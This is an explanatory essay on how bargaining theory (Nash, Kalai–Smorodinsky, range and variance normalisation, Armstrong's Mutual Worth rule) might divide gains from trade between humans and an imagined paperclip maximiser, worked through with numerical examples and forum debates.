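# Fair division of gains from trade between agents with very different values, such as humans and a paperclip maximiser

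## What are the two sides dividing, and why is it hard?

When two parties can each do better by working together than separately, they can divide the extra that cooperation brings. Bargaining theory is the branch of game theory that studies how rational parties would share that extra. It took its modern form from a short 1950 paper by the mathematician John Nash, and moral philosophers have since used its tools to ask how the parties ought to share. Most of the worked cases involve people who want roughly the same things, such as money or wine. It is harder to say what a fair split would be when one party wants human beings to live and do well, the other wants only paperclips, and neither values what the other wants, even though they can still benefit from working together.

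The second party is a *paperclip maximiser*, or Clippy for short, an imagined agent whose only goal is that more paperclips exist. LessWrong's *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly “Paperclip maximizer”)*, a reference page on a forum about rationality and AI, says that Eliezer Yudkowsky first mentioned the idea on a mailing list. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* used it to illustrate that a machine far cleverer than any human could have a completely arbitrary goal. Yudkowsky's *Paperclip maximizer* defines it more strictly, as an agent that values an outcome in proportion to the number of paperclips multiplied by the seconds that each one lasts. Clippy need not feel anything to "want" paperclips in this sense, which means only that it picks whichever action it expects to lead to more of them.

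### The vocabulary

A *utility function* assigns numbers to outcomes to represent an agent's preferences, including preferences over gambles. If Ann is indifferent between a guaranteed week in Wales and a coin toss between a week in Rome and no holiday, then with Rome at 1 and no holiday at 0, Wales is at 0.5. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, as they are for Celsius and Fahrenheit. Nash (1950) notes in *The Bargaining Problem* that if *u* represents someone's preferences, so does *au* + *b* for any positive *a*. Adding Ann's utility to Clippy's is therefore meaningless without a way to convert between their scales.

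*Gains from trade* are what each side gets from an agreement beyond what it would get without one. The discussion under *The Geometric Importance of Side Payments*, a forum post on bargaining, gives the example of a shirt that a merchant values at $5 and a customer values at $15. If the shirt sells at any price in between, the two share a gain of $10.

The *disagreement point* is what each side gets if they don't reach an agreement; in the shop, the merchant keeps the shirt and the customer keeps the cash. An outcome is *Pareto efficient* when neither side can do better without the other doing worse. If a vegetarian gets the steak at lunch and a meat-eater gets the tofu, the outcome is not Pareto efficient, because both would be happier if they swapped.

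Nash's bargainers have "the opportunity to collaborate for mutual benefit in more than one way". If there were only one way, they would just have to take it or leave it. Choosing among several is harder because some suit one side better.

### The substance S game

*The True Prisoner's Dilemma* (Yudkowsky, 2008) describes a scenario in which four billion people have a fatal disease that only substance S can cure. Humans can produce substance S only by working with a paperclip maximiser from another dimension, which can use it to make paperclips. The maximiser cares only about paperclips in its own universe, so humans can't win its cooperation by offering to make paperclips in ours or threatening to destroy them. The two have never dealt with each other before and never will again. Just before the link between the universes collapses, each side gets one chance to seize more of substance S,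 but doing so destroys some of it. In game theory terms, a side *defects* if it seizes more and *cooperates* if it holds back.

| | Clippy cooperates | Clippy defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Humans cooperate | 2 billion lives, 2 paperclips | 0 lives, 3 paperclips |
| Humans defect | 3 billion lives, 0 paperclips | 1 billion lives, 1 paperclip |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by defecting, whatever the other does. Humans save a billion more people, and Clippy gets one more paperclip. But if both defect, they end up with 1 billion lives and 1 paperclip, when they could have had 2 billion and 2 by cooperating.

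In the textbook Prisoner's Dilemma, two arrested criminals each decide whether to testify against the other, and readers have to imagine being one of them and not caring what happens to the other. Yudkowsky thinks readers can't do this, because humans evolved with sympathy and a sense of fairness, so they fix on mutual cooperation and look for ways to justify it. He uses a paperclip maximiser as the other player to avoid this problem.

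Some arithmetic supports him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* (2021) includes a prisoner's dilemma from the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit with the same payoffs as the substance S game. Two soldiers guarding a mountain pass can each stay or flee. Both get 2 if both stay and 1 if both flee. If only one flees, the deserter gets 3, and the one who stays dies and gets 0. Suppose a soldier values the comrade's payoff at a fraction *k* of their own. If the comrade stays, staying is worth 2 + 2*k* and fleeing is worth 3. If the comrade flees, staying is worth 3*k* and fleeing is worth 1 + *k*. Staying is better in both cases when *k* is above ½, so a soldier who cares about the other more than half as much as about themselves should stay and faces no dilemma. (A careful game theorist would say that the original payoffs should already have included this concern.)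 Many readers probably give the comrade's payoff some such weight without noticing, which hardly any would do for a payoff in paperclips.

A teacher of game theory objected in the comments under the post that the entries in a payoff table are supposed to sum up everything a player cares about, including what happens to the other player, and that textbooks mostly get this right. Yudkowsky replied that students won't absorb this, however often they are told, until they see a case where the payoffs really do reflect everything the players care about.

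He also chose the numbers to make readers indignant. If both sides cooperate, a billion more people die than if only humans defect, and Clippy gains 2 more paperclips. He specifies that Clippy will take no pleasure in gaining them and will feel neither hurt nor betrayed if it loses them. It seems unfair, he writes, "so great a sacrifice by us, for so little gain". One commenter wrote Clippy's version of the complaint, in which humans already have billions of nearly identical minds running and are making a fuss over one billion of them. The parallel is fair, since Clippy cares as little about human deaths as humans do about paperclips.

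### Cooperating is one problem and dividing is another

Much of the argument over the prisoner's dilemma, including most of the comments under Yudkowsky's post, is about whether a rational agent should cooperate. But even if both sides can sign an agreement that neither can break, they still have to decide on its terms.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case in which Claudia and Laura each claim a share of a bottle of wine. If the claims add up to no more than one bottle, each gets what she claimed. Otherwise they fight, and both end up worse off than if they had claimed nothing. Both have excellent reason to avoid the fight, but that doesn't settle how they should split the wine. A 90–10 split avoids the fight just as well as a 50–50 one, and if Laura claims nine tenths, the best Claudia can do is claim the remaining tenth.

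The substance S game also has a range of deals that both sides could accept, even though its table has only four cells. If mutual defection is the disagreement point, failed talks leave 1 billion lives and 1 paperclip. If the agreement can include a coin toss, the best deal for humans that Clippy has no reason to refuse is an even toss between (2 billion lives, 2 paperclips) and (3 billion lives, 0 paperclips), which averages 2.5 billion lives and 1 paperclip. Clippy's favourite among the deals that humans could accept is the mirror image, which averages 1 billion lives and 2.5 paperclips. So the expected number of people saved could be anything from 1 billion to 2.5 billion, depending on which deal the two sides agree on.

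Even-handedness picks out one point in the range. Exchange the two sides, writing "billion lives" for "paperclips" and the other way round, and the table stays the same. A rule that treats the sides alike and wastes nothing therefore has to choose 2 billion lives and 2 paperclips. Nash makes this one of his assumptions: when the situation is symmetric, the solution is too. (Strictly, the symmetry also requires that humans value the third billion lives saved as much as the second, so that it carries over to gambles.)

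On a human moral view, the best deal is clearly 3 billion lives and no paperclips instead. Clippy would refuse it, because it gets 1 paperclip without any agreement. The conflict is between an even-handed rule that gives up a billion lives for 2 paperclips and a moral view that favours a deal no paperclip maximiser would accept.

Readers of the post argued about whether an impartial judge could settle the matter. One said that an impartial observer, who would have to value one billion human lives the same as one paperclip, would choose mutual cooperation. Another replied that there is nothing impartial about giving up billions of lives "to go through the motions of satisfying non-sentient processes". The first commenter seems to have meant impartial between two sets of preferences, and the second something closer to impartial between beings whom an outcome can harm. In a quarrel between two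 people these usually amount to the same thing, which may be why the textbook cases never required a choice between them.

### The two-stock example

Yudkowsky's table is symmetric by design, so we need a slightly more complex case to show what happens when the two sides differ in how well they can use things.

A store holds 150 tonnes of metal and 50 tonnes of organic matter. It has two locks. Humans hold the key to one and Clippy holds the key to the other, and without an agreement both get nothing. Each side can make something of either material:

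| | Human good per tonne | Paperclips per tonne |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Metal (150 tonnes) | 1 unit | 2 units |
| Organic matter (50 tonnes) | 10 units | 1 unit |

A unit of human good might be a year of food and shelter for one person, and a unit of paperclips might be one crate. Unlike the substance S game, this case fits the simple kind of bargaining Nash analysed, in which neither party can take anything, or otherwise affect the other's well-being, without the other's consent.

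If humans take all the metal and Clippy takes all the organic matter, the result is 150 units of human good and 50 units of paperclips, or (150, 50). This is a poor deal, because both sides gain by swapping a tonne of metal for a tonne of organic matter. With each swap, humans lose 1 unit and gain 10, while Clippy loses 1 and gains 2. After fifty swaps, Clippy has no organic matter left and the result is (600, 100). Both are better off and neither had to care about the other's project, so gains from trade don't depend on shared values. If anything, it helps here that the two sides put the materials to such different uses.

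Giving humans all the organic matter and Clippy all the metal yields (500, 300). This is efficient, but so are many other deals. From (500, 300), humans can get more only by taking some of the metal, and Clippy loses 2 for each unit they gain, down to (650, 0) if they take all of it. Clippy can get more only by taking organic matter, and humans lose 10 for each unit it gains, down to (0, 350). On a graph, the efficient deals form a line with a bend at (500, 300). Efficiency rules out the deals below this line, but it doesn't help choose among the deals on it, which include the two ends where one side gets everything.

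The deal at the bend is appealing because each side gets the material it uses better. It is harder to say whether the deal is fair. Comparing humans' 500 with Clippy's 300 doesn't show that humans came out ahead, because Clippy's figure would be 600 if we counted paperclips in half-crates.

### What money hides

People who trade seldom have this problem, because they can measure their gains in money. The merchant and the customer have a gain of $10 to share, and a price of $10 leaves each $5 better off. They may haggle over the price, but both know what an equal split would be.

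In Nash's own example, Bill has a book, a whip, a ball, a bat and a box, and Jack has a pen, a toy, a knife and a hat. They can barter but have no money. Nash assigns each object a utility for Bill and a utility for Jack, and his rule picks the deal with the largest product of the two gains. In that deal, Bill gives Jack everything except the box, and Jack gives Bill everything except the hat. Bill gains 12 on his scale and Jack gains 5 on his, but we can't tell from these numbers who did better because, as Nash warns, the scales are arbitrary.

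Suppose instead that the same numbers are dollars. Helmedag (2018), in *Barter, efficiency, and money prices*, points out that one of the goods in Nash's barter goes to someone who values it less than its owner did. From Nash's figures, this must be the ball, which is worth 2 to Bill and 1 to Jack. If Bill keeps the ball, he is $14 better off and Jack is $4 better off. Bill can then pay Jack $5, so that each gains $9. Nash's solution also gives them equal money profits when both can use money as their measure of utility. But Helmedag's point about the ball makes sense only if the numbers are dollars. If they are just utilities, we may double all of Jack's, which makes the ball worth 2 to each of them.

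*The Geometric Importance of Side Payments* gives a more extreme case. Alice and Bob must share 100 tokens, which Alice can cash in for a penny each and Bob for $10 million each. If they can only divide the tokens, an even split gives Alice 50 cents and Bob half a billion dollars. If Bob can also make payments, he should take every token, collect a billion dollars and give Alice some of it. The writer thinks Alice should get half, because the billion can't exist without her agreement. A commenter disagrees, because that gives Bob no credit for his far better exchange rate. Payments don't settle what share each should get, but they turn the dispute into one about dividing a sum of money. They also show that Bob values the tokens more, since he can buy them from Alice at a price she is glad to accept.

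All this depends on both sides wanting something whose value to each is proportional to its quantity, and which benefits each about equally. A dollar, for example, buys Alice and Bob the same lunch. In the substance S game, the two sides have nothing to pay each other with. In other cases, Clippy might well accept dollars if it could spend them on wire, but a dollar would then buy some number of paperclips for Clippy and some amount of human good for the humans, and nobody would know how to compare the two, which was the original problem.

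In the two-stock example, both sides want metal and organic matter, but which side seems to have done better depends on which material is used as the currency, and neither is a better choice than the other. At (500, 300), humans have as much good as 500 tonnes of metal would have given them, and Clippy has as many paperclips as it could have made from 150 tonnes, so humans seem to have done more than three times as well. Measured in organic matter, the same deal is worth 50 tonnes to humans and 300 tonnes to Clippy, so Clippy seems to have done six times as well.

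## Can the two sides' gains be measured on one scale?

Which side did better at (500, 300) depends on whether we measure gains in metal or in organic matter, so neither works as a common currency. The other option is to compare the two utilities directly. Whether that makes sense depends on what a utility function records, which is less than the word "utility" suggests.

### Why the zero and the unit are arbitrary

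*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, an introduction to decision theory, contrasts temperature with length. If your arm is four times as long as your pencil in centimetres, it is also four times as long in inches, because only the unit is a matter of convention. But a room at 20°C isn't twice as warm as one at 10°C, since in Fahrenheit those temperatures are 68 and 50. On both scales, though, a rise from 10°C to 30°C is twice a rise from 10°C to 20°C.

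Utility is like temperature in this respect. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that numbers can represent an agent's preferences over gambles if those preferences meet a few consistency conditions. For instance, the agent must be able to compare any two prospects, and must not prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. We can choose the numbers for two of the outcomes freely, as we did for Ann's week in Rome and no holiday.

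An agent's preferences over gambles limit how its utilities can be rescaled. Suppose 0, 100 and 200 crates of paperclips have utilities 0, 1 and 2 for Clippy, so that it is indifferent between 100 crates for certain and an even chance of 200 or none. Squaring the utilities gives 0, 1 and 4. The ranking of the three outcomes is the same, but the gamble now has an expected utility of 2, while 100 crates for certain has a utility of 1. The new utilities therefore describe a different agent, one that is risk-seeking.

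Each agent's unit of value can be chosen freely, and nothing ties one agent's unit to the other's. Clippy picks the same action in every situation whether a crate of paperclips counts for 1 or for 1,000. So even perfect knowledge of how humans and Clippy behave wouldn't reveal how many units of human good a crate is worth. The strength of Clippy's desire for paperclips can't settle this either, because a strong desire could only mean that Clippy would give up other things to get them, and it cares about nothing else.

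### Two simple rules and two monsters

Suppose an arbitrator tells the two sides to share the store so that each ends up with the same number of units. If humans start with 500 and Clippy with 300, humans hand over about 18 tonnes of organic matter, and both have about 318. If the arbitrator then counts crates in pairs, Clippy's 318 crates become 159 units, so humans have to hand over more until both sides have about 167. This change of unit alone leaves humans with about 150 fewer units of good and Clippy with about 15 more crates.

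The arbitrator might instead add the two numbers and choose the division with the largest total. The pairs below show how both rules divide the store under different ways of counting, if a crate holds 1,000 paperclips. Each pair gives units of human good first and crates second.

| Clippy's output counted in | Equal numbers | Largest total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single paperclips | (650, 0.65) | (0, 350) |
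| Half-crates | (520, 260) | (500, 300) |
| Crates | (318, 318) | (500, 300) |
| Pairs of crates | (167, 333) | (500, 300) ties with (650, 0) |
| Lots of 100 crates | (3.5, 350) | (650, 0) |

Adding the gains is less sensitive to the choice of units than equalising them. Adding picks the deal at the bend whenever a crate counts for more than half a unit of human good and less than ten. Outside that range, adding gives everything to one side, while equalising favours the other. For example, counting single paperclips makes Clippy's gains huge, so adding gives it the whole store and equalising gives it less than one crate. Counting in hundreds does the reverse.

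Online writing about utilitarianism illustrates this problem with two *Sesame Street* characters. Cookie Monster gets a bazillion units of utility from every cookie, so anyone who maximises total utility has to spend nearly everything on cookies for him. Philosophers call such a creature a utility monster. Oscar the Grouch hates everything, and even the best possible world raises him only from zero to a bazillionth of a unit. He barely affects the total, but someone who wants to raise the worst-off party as high as possible has to spend nearly everything on him. In the table, the same Clippy can be in either position, depending on the scale used to measure the value it gets from paperclips.

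### Impossible to compare, or only difficult?

Many people find it hard to accept that the two sides' gains can't be measured on one scale, because we compare other people's gains and losses all the time. A speck of dust in Adam's eye is obviously less bad than torture for Eve. In an online argument about fairness between AIs that know each other's source code, one participant complained that theorists had treated a practical difficulty as a conceptual impossibility. And if one party is doing far better than the other, that seems relevant to what is fair, so a rule that ignores it leaves out relevant information.

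Others replied that the example compares pain, which is a mental state. A utility function in the technical sense only describes which prospects an agent would choose, and two functions that describe the same choices are equivalent for every purpose. The disagreement was largely resolved by the end, because the objector had meant well-being all along and thought that fairness should be about well-being. Each side was probably right about the quantity it had in mind.

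It seldom matters whether we compare well-being or preference satisfaction between Adam and Eve, since they have similar nervous systems and mostly want to avoid the same things, but it matters a great deal with Clippy. When somebody asked how to measure the well-being of a self-modifying AI, the objector had no suggestions and wasn't sure they would care about it even if it could be measured. If Clippy feels nothing, its gain in well-being is zero under any deal, so a comparison of well-being leaves nothing to divide fairly. Comparing the two sides' gains then means comparing preferences, using a conversion rate that the preferences themselves don't supply.

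### From worst to best

A theorem of the economist John Harsanyi shows why it is hard to avoid adding the parties' utilities together. If a rule for making joint decisions is as consistent over gambles as a single rational agent, and favours whatever makes one party better off and none worse off, then it must act as though it maximised a weighted sum of the parties' utilities. The theorem doesn't determine the weights, so they still have to be chosen.

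The simplest proposal is *range normalisation*, which sets each party's worst outcome to 0 and its best to 1. In the two-stock example, 650 units of human good and 350 crates each become 1, so a crate is worth about 1.9 units of human good. The deal at the bend then scores 0.77 for humans and 0.86 for Clippy. The total is 1.63, compared with 1 at either end. Counting Clippy's output in pairs wouldn't change these scores.

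The economist Amartya Sen objected that other scales are just as symmetrical as one fixed by the worst and best options. For example, one could set the worst option to 0 and make the values of all the options sum to 1. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord, in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, think that some of these scales are better than others, and judge them by whether they give each party "equal say". (They mostly discuss how to weigh rival moral theories, but the mathematics is the same.) Sen's alternative does badly on this test. Suppose one party finds nearly every option fine apart from a few disasters, and another finds nearly every option poor apart from a few triumphs. Their preferences are mirror images, so they ought to have the same influence, but on Sen's scale the second has much more.

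Range normalisation passes that test but fails another, because it uses only each person's highest and lowest values. Suppose Kate and Ben are choosing among ten holidays. Kate likes five equally and dislikes the other five equally. Ben loves one, hates one and finds the other eight middling. On a scale from 0 to 1, Kate has five 1s and five 0s, while Ben has a 1, a 0 and eight scores of 0.5. If Kate dislikes the holiday Ben loves, it loses to any middling one that she likes, because choosing his favourite would lower her score by 1 and raise his by only 0.5. Kate will get her way in almost every such choice, only because she scores every holiday at one extreme or the other.

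MacAskill and colleagues give a grimmer example. Sophie is 99% confident in a form of utilitarianism on which the worst outcome is ten billion lives of agony, and 1% confident in a theory that absolutely forbids lying. A murderer comes to the door, and a lie would save her family. Under range normalisation, the lie is as bad on the second theory as the ten billion lives of agony are on the first, so Sophie should tell the truth, even if her confidence in the second theory were only 0.000001%.

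They favour *variance normalisation*, which rescales each party's utilities so that they all have the same variance (the average squared distance from the mean). Ben's scores lie mostly in the middle, so this stretches his differences by a factor of about 2.2 relative to Kate's. Moving from a middling holiday to his favourite now counts for about 1.12 against her 1, so he gets his favourite.

Both methods need to know which outcomes to include, and for humans and Clippy this matters more than the choice between range and variance. A narrow version includes only the available deals. This treats every negotiation as equally important to everyone, and with three parties it can produce a cycle in which every deal loses to another. Suppose humans rank three deals A, B, C, Clippy ranks them B, C, A, and a stapler maximiser ranks them C, A, B. When only two deals are available, each party's favourite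 scores 1 and the other scores 0, so the majority wins. A then beats B, B beats C, and C beats A.

MacAskill and colleagues therefore prefer a broad version, which covers every option the party might ever face, weighted by how likely it was to face them, though they admit that this version is much harder to use. It can also overturn the answer in the two-stock example. If humans would be content with one galaxy and Clippy could use a billion, a crate is only a tiny fraction of Clippy's range up to the best outcome imaginable, so humans get the whole store. If Clippy's utility has no upper limit, there is no best outcome to set to 1.

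A common scale can also fail to settle how to divide the gains. In *the single-resource example*, humans and Clippy have 100 tonnes of one uniform material to share, and each side's gain is proportional to the tonnes it gets. Range normalisation makes a tonne worth one hundredth to each side, so every split adds up to 1 and the method scores 50–50 and 99–1 equally. Range normalisation also removes differences in stakes. In *The Geometric Importance of Side Payments*, Alice could cash all of the hundred tokens for a dollar and Bob could cash them all for a billion. Range normalisation treats these gains as equal, even though the two sides have a common currency and the difference is real. Some would rather keep such differences.

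A normalisation can be interpreted in three ways. It could be a claim that the two best outcomes really are equally good for the two parties. It could be a deliberate correction to stop a utility monster from dominating, even though its preferences really are stronger. Or it could be a convention for reaching agreement where there is no fact about how the gains compare. MacAskill and colleagues leave all three open. The first is hard to believe for humans and Clippy, and the second presupposes a true comparison that nobody knows how to make. Normalisation makes more sense as a convention, but each party can still ask why it should accept this convention when another would give it more.

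### The slug and the galaxy

Stuart Armstrong's *Gains from trade* (2013) reports that researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute had looked for a single method of settling negotiations and merging moral theories. The weighting with the most good properties was "a very silly one", range normalisation, which rescales each side's utility so that the gap between best and worst outcomes is the same for both. Armstrong objects that this ignores power. In his example, the New Republic, which commands the armies and industry of a galaxy, meets a slug that owns a leaf at most. Range normalisation would devote a sizeable part of the galaxy's production to pleasing the slug. The Republic would never agree to that, and it isn't clearly fair either, since the Republic's preferences combine those of countless individuals.

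Armstrong suggests that what a party really offers in a trade is influence over its decisions. When two agents expect to deal with each other again, he thinks they should put their utility functions on a common scale, add them together and both maximise the sum. The scale should then reflect how much each would give to control the other. He calls the result the *Mutual Worth* solution:

- Each party's 0 is the default, meaning what it gets if there is no deal.
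- Each party's 1 is what it would get if it had complete control over the other's decisions.
- The parties choose the outcome with the largest sum.

Suppose the galaxy is worth a billion leaves and both sides value leaves in proportion to their number. Complete control over the slug would gain the Republic one leaf, so a leaf counts for 1 on the Republic's scale. Complete control over the Republic would gain the slug a billion leaves, so a leaf counts for a billionth on the slug's scale. The Republic's wishes therefore dominate the sum, as Armstrong intended.

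In the substance S game, if the default is mutual defection, each side would gain 2 units from controlling the other. The outcome with the largest sum is 2 billion lives and 2 paperclips. In the two-stock example, neither side has anything without a deal, so the scale is the same as under range normalisation and the answer is (500, 300).

Suppose Clippy can get at the metal by itself, and only the organic matter still needs both keys. Without a deal, Clippy has 300 crates and humans have nothing. Complete control over humans would bring Clippy just 50 more crates, while complete control over Clippy would bring humans 650 units of good. Setting these two gains equal makes each crate count for 13 units of human good. A tonne of organic matter makes either 1 crate or 10 units of human good, so all of it goes to Clippy. Clippy ends up with 350 crates and humans with nothing, although humans could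 have had 500 units while Clippy kept the 300 crates it could get alone.

A party can end up worse off than with no deal. Under Armstrong's rule, the parties choose the outcome with the highest total score, even if it scores ½ for one side and −¼ for the other. Armstrong expects such losses to be rare and defends accepting the risk as a good bet. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives both parties the same fraction *h* of the largest gain each could hope for. Armstrong's rule gives them *x* and *y*, where *x* + *y* is at least 2*h*, so someone equally likely to be in either position can expect (*x* + *y*)/2, which is at least *h*. He adds that nobody can lose more than they could have gained, so the Republic could lose at most a leaf.

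### Where Mutual Worth goes wrong

Two examples in the comments, which other readers credit to Wei Dai, show that the results can be odd. In one, Alice and Bob each own one unit of a resource. Alice's utility is the amount she has. Bob's is too, up to one unit, but beyond that each unit is worth only a ninth as much to him, and after 1.9 he wants no more. His utility can therefore rise from 1 to 1.1 at most. The Mutual Worth scale counts this maximum gain of 0.1 as 1, which multiplies all his utilities by ten, so each extra unit counts for 10/9 if Bob gets it and 1 if Alice does. Bob ends up with 1.9 units and Alice with 0.1, because the scale gives his utility more weight the less he can gain.

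Armstrong agreed with the calculation but not the explanation. He thought Bob benefits from having little to gain in total, whatever the shape of his preferences. If Alice's utility instead jumped to 2 when she reached 1.05 units, she would get 1.05 and Bob would keep 0.95.

In the other example, Alice and Carol both value resources in proportion to their amount, and Alice has slightly more. To apply this to the single-resource example, suppose that without a deal humans would have 49 tonnes and Clippy 51. Control over Clippy is then worth 51 tonnes to humans, and control over humans is worth 49 to Clippy. A tonne therefore counts for more on Clippy's side (1/49) than on the human side (1/51), so Clippy takes all 100. If two tonnes move from Clippy to humans before the talks, humans take all 100 instead. A commenter also pointed out that Alice would now refuse a gift that made both of them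 richer if it left Carol the richer of the two, and thought it might help to fix the default before any such offer.

Armstrong accepted this as well. When both utilities are proportional to resources, the possible deals form a straight line, and the deal that maximises a sum of the utilities is almost always at one end. Wei Dai saw this as a reason to consider rules that don't maximise a sum, such as Nash's, which often give a deal somewhere in the middle. Armstrong asked why the middle is better if the utilities already include each party's dislike of risk. He also thought the case was unrealistic, because in practice extra resources are worth less to those who already have plenty, and long straight lines are rare.

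That last reply is reasonable for people but weaker for a paperclip maximiser, whose utility is by definition proportional to the number of paperclips. The maximiser is in exactly Alice's position. If human needs are easier to satisfy, then humans are in Bob's position, and the rule heavily favours them for a reason unrelated to the worth of human lives.

Critics have challenged the defence of the rule as a good bet. In one objection, Alice is equally likely to meet Carol, who is slightly richer than she is, or Dave, who has almost nothing, so she has an even chance of losing everything and an even chance of gaining almost nothing. Armstrong replied that he had assumed complete ignorance about whom one might meet, and that someone who knew this much would prefer another rule. A second critic said that averaging *x* and *y* proves nothing because they are on different scales, with the weaker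 party's units always standing for larger real gains. Armstrong answered that with complicated enough values one could meet both a situation and its mirror image at either scale, though he conceded that a proper argument would need probabilities for the preferences of unknown partners. In any case, the defence doesn't help two parties who meet once and know which side they are on, because it relies on the chance of being in either position.

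The same critic doubted that the rule was even-handed between strong and weak. Suppose Alice and Bob can find a treasure together, but alone Bob could find a third of it and Alice none. The whole treasure is then worth 1 on her scale and 1.5 on his. Alice gets an object only if its share of the treasure's total value is at least 1.5 times as large for her as for Bob, so if their tastes are alike, Bob gets everything. Armstrong answered that Alice would still get the things she especially liked, and that if Bob could find most of the treasure alone, she wasn't contributing much.

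The richer agent does not always get the money, either. The critic proposed a case in which Alice has $1,000, Bob has $1,100, and all they can do is give each other money. If both value money in proportion to its amount, Alice hands over everything, and the critic thought that no preferences could make Bob do the same. Armstrong gave a counterexample. Suppose that gaining all the other's money raises each agent's score by 1 on their own scale, while losing everything lowers Alice's score by 1 and Bob's by only 0.5. Alice then gets all the money, because the sum of their changes in score is 0.5 if she takes it, and 0 if Bob takes it or they both keep what they have.

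The strongest objection is probably the example of a self-centred slug that cares intensely about its own leaf and would only slightly prefer a galaxy full of leaves to the present one. Control over the Republic is worth little to the slug, so the scale magnifies the slug's wishes just as it magnifies the Republic's. Armstrong replied that a slug with little to gain also has little to lose, and that nothing else general follows about whose preferences win. But he had set out to measure power, and his scale measures how little each side could gain from the other. A party may have little to gain because it already owns a galaxy, or because it doesn't care. The commenter added that if everyone bargained like this, agents would benefit from making themselves care less about whatever they didn't expect to influence.

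### Lying about what you want

A party could misreport its preferences instead of changing them. Under range normalisation, it gains influence by rating every deal it likes at 1 and every other deal at 0. Variance normalisation discourages this, because pushing scores to the extremes raises their variance, which shrinks every difference on that party's scale. Misreporting becomes much more powerful once the parties bargain from a default.

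In *Even with default points, systems remain exploitable*, Armstrong (2013) examines his own rule, Mutual Worth, along with the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and the Nash solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. He calls an outcome *admissible* if a rule could choose it. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky and Nash solutions, both parties must prefer the outcome to the default. Under Mutual Worth, its sum must be higher than the default's. Leaving aside outcomes that involve a lottery, Armstrong shows that a party who knows everyone's preferences can force any of the three rules to choose whichever admissible outcome it likes. The party does this by lowering its declared utility for every other admissible outcome until only the one it wants is still admissible.

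Under Mutual Worth and Kalai–Smorodinsky, the liar has to keep its declared best outcome at the same level, which it can do by pretending to love something the other side detests. Under Kalai–Smorodinsky, it must also adjust its declared value for the outcome it wants so that the gains look equal. Armstrong thinks this weakness counts most against Kalai–Smorodinsky, which gives up maximising anything for the sake of fairness and still gives no protection against lying. An honest party facing a well-informed liar will "gain epsilon more than the default point", which is almost nothing, and believe that it got a good deal.

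In the two-stock example, humans could claim that (648, 4) is the only deal better for them than leaving the store locked, and Clippy could claim the same of (10, 349). If both do this, no deal appears better for both sides, and the store stays locked. Humans are better placed to lie, because a liar needs to know the other side's preferences and tell a believable story. Anyone who has heard of a paperclip maximiser knows what it wants, while Clippy would have to take humans' word for what a tonne of organic matter is worth to them.

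## What split do the standard bargaining rules give?

Bargaining theory has two standard rules that can divide the store without a common scale for human good and paperclips. Both are *scale-free*, meaning that they pick the same deal even if we change the units or zero point of either side's utility. Rachmilevitch (2012), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, writes that both treat utilities as "meaningless numbers", unlike rules that equalise or add them. The two rules give nearly the same split in the two-stock example, but they arrive at it differently, and critics have attacked both methods.

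### Multiplying the gains

The *Nash solution* is the deal with the largest product of the two sides' gains. In the two-stock example, this product is units of human good multiplied by crates of paperclips. At (500, 300), it is 150,000. If humans also take a tonne of metal, the product falls to 501 × 298, or 149,298. If Clippy takes a tonne of organic matter instead, it falls to 490 × 301, or 147,490. Moving further in either direction lowers it more, so the Nash solution is the deal at the bend, where humans get 50 tonnes and Clippy gets 150. Counting paperclips in half-crates would double every product, so the same deal would still have the largest one.

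Few people would think of multiplying the gains if someone asked them for a fair split. The case for it is that Nash proved that no other rule meets four conditions, or axioms:

- *Efficiency*: the rule never picks a deal if another would be better for both sides.
- *Freedom from scale*: the units and zeros of the two utility functions make no difference.
- *Symmetry*: if the set of possible deals looks the same with the two sides exchanged, they gain equally.
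- *Independence*: if the rule picks a deal, and some of the other deals then become impossible, it still picks the same one.

Efficiency is easy to accept when one party is Clippy, because Clippy doesn't mind humans gaining something that doesn't reduce the number of paperclips. Scale invariance stops Clippy from getting more by counting single paperclips, and stops humans from getting more by pointing out that each of their units is a year of somebody's life.

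Nash meant his symmetry axiom to express "equality of bargaining skill". It does not imply that paperclips matter as much as people. As a prediction, the axiom could easily be wrong, because a paperclip maximiser might be a far better negotiator than any human. It is more plausible as a condition on an arbitrator, who shouldn't favour a side for being good at haggling.

Independence needs more defence. Nash argues that if both sides would accept a deal as fair out of a large set, they should also be willing to agree in advance to ignore some of the other deals, so ruling those out would not change the outcome.

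We can apply Nash's proof to the store. Imagine a larger set of deals, bounded by a straight line from (1000, 0) to (0, 600). If we measure human good in units of 1000 and crates in units of 600, the line runs from (1, 0) to (0, 1), and swapping the two sides leaves it unchanged. Symmetry and efficiency then require the midpoint, which is (500, 300) in the original units. Every deal possible in the real store is on or below this line, so the real problem is the imaginary one with some deals removed. The midpoint is still available, so by independence it is still the answer. The same construction works for any set of deals that includes lotteries, using the line whose midpoint is the deal with the largest product. No deal can lie above that line, because a lottery between it and the midpoint, with a small enough chance of the higher deal, would have a larger product than the midpoint.

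### Deals that nobody was going to choose

Removing the imaginary deals lowered the most that humans could hope for from 1,000 to 650, and the most that Clippy could hope for from 600 to 350. Humans kept 65% of their best prospect and Clippy kept 58%, so humans might argue that their claim is now the stronger one, but independence rules out this argument.

*Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (Kalai and Smorodinsky, 1975) keeps the other three axioms and replaces independence with *monotonicity*. Roughly, if the most one side can get rises for every amount the other might get, that side shouldn't end up with less. The only rule that satisfies all four axioms is the *Kalai–Smorodinsky solution*, which picks the efficient deal that gives each side the same fraction of the largest gain it could hope for. The deal at the bend gives humans 77% of their largest gain and Clippy 86% of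 its own. Moving about 12 tonnes of metal from Clippy to humans brings both to 79%. The result is about (512, 276), with 62 tonnes for humans and 138 for Clippy.

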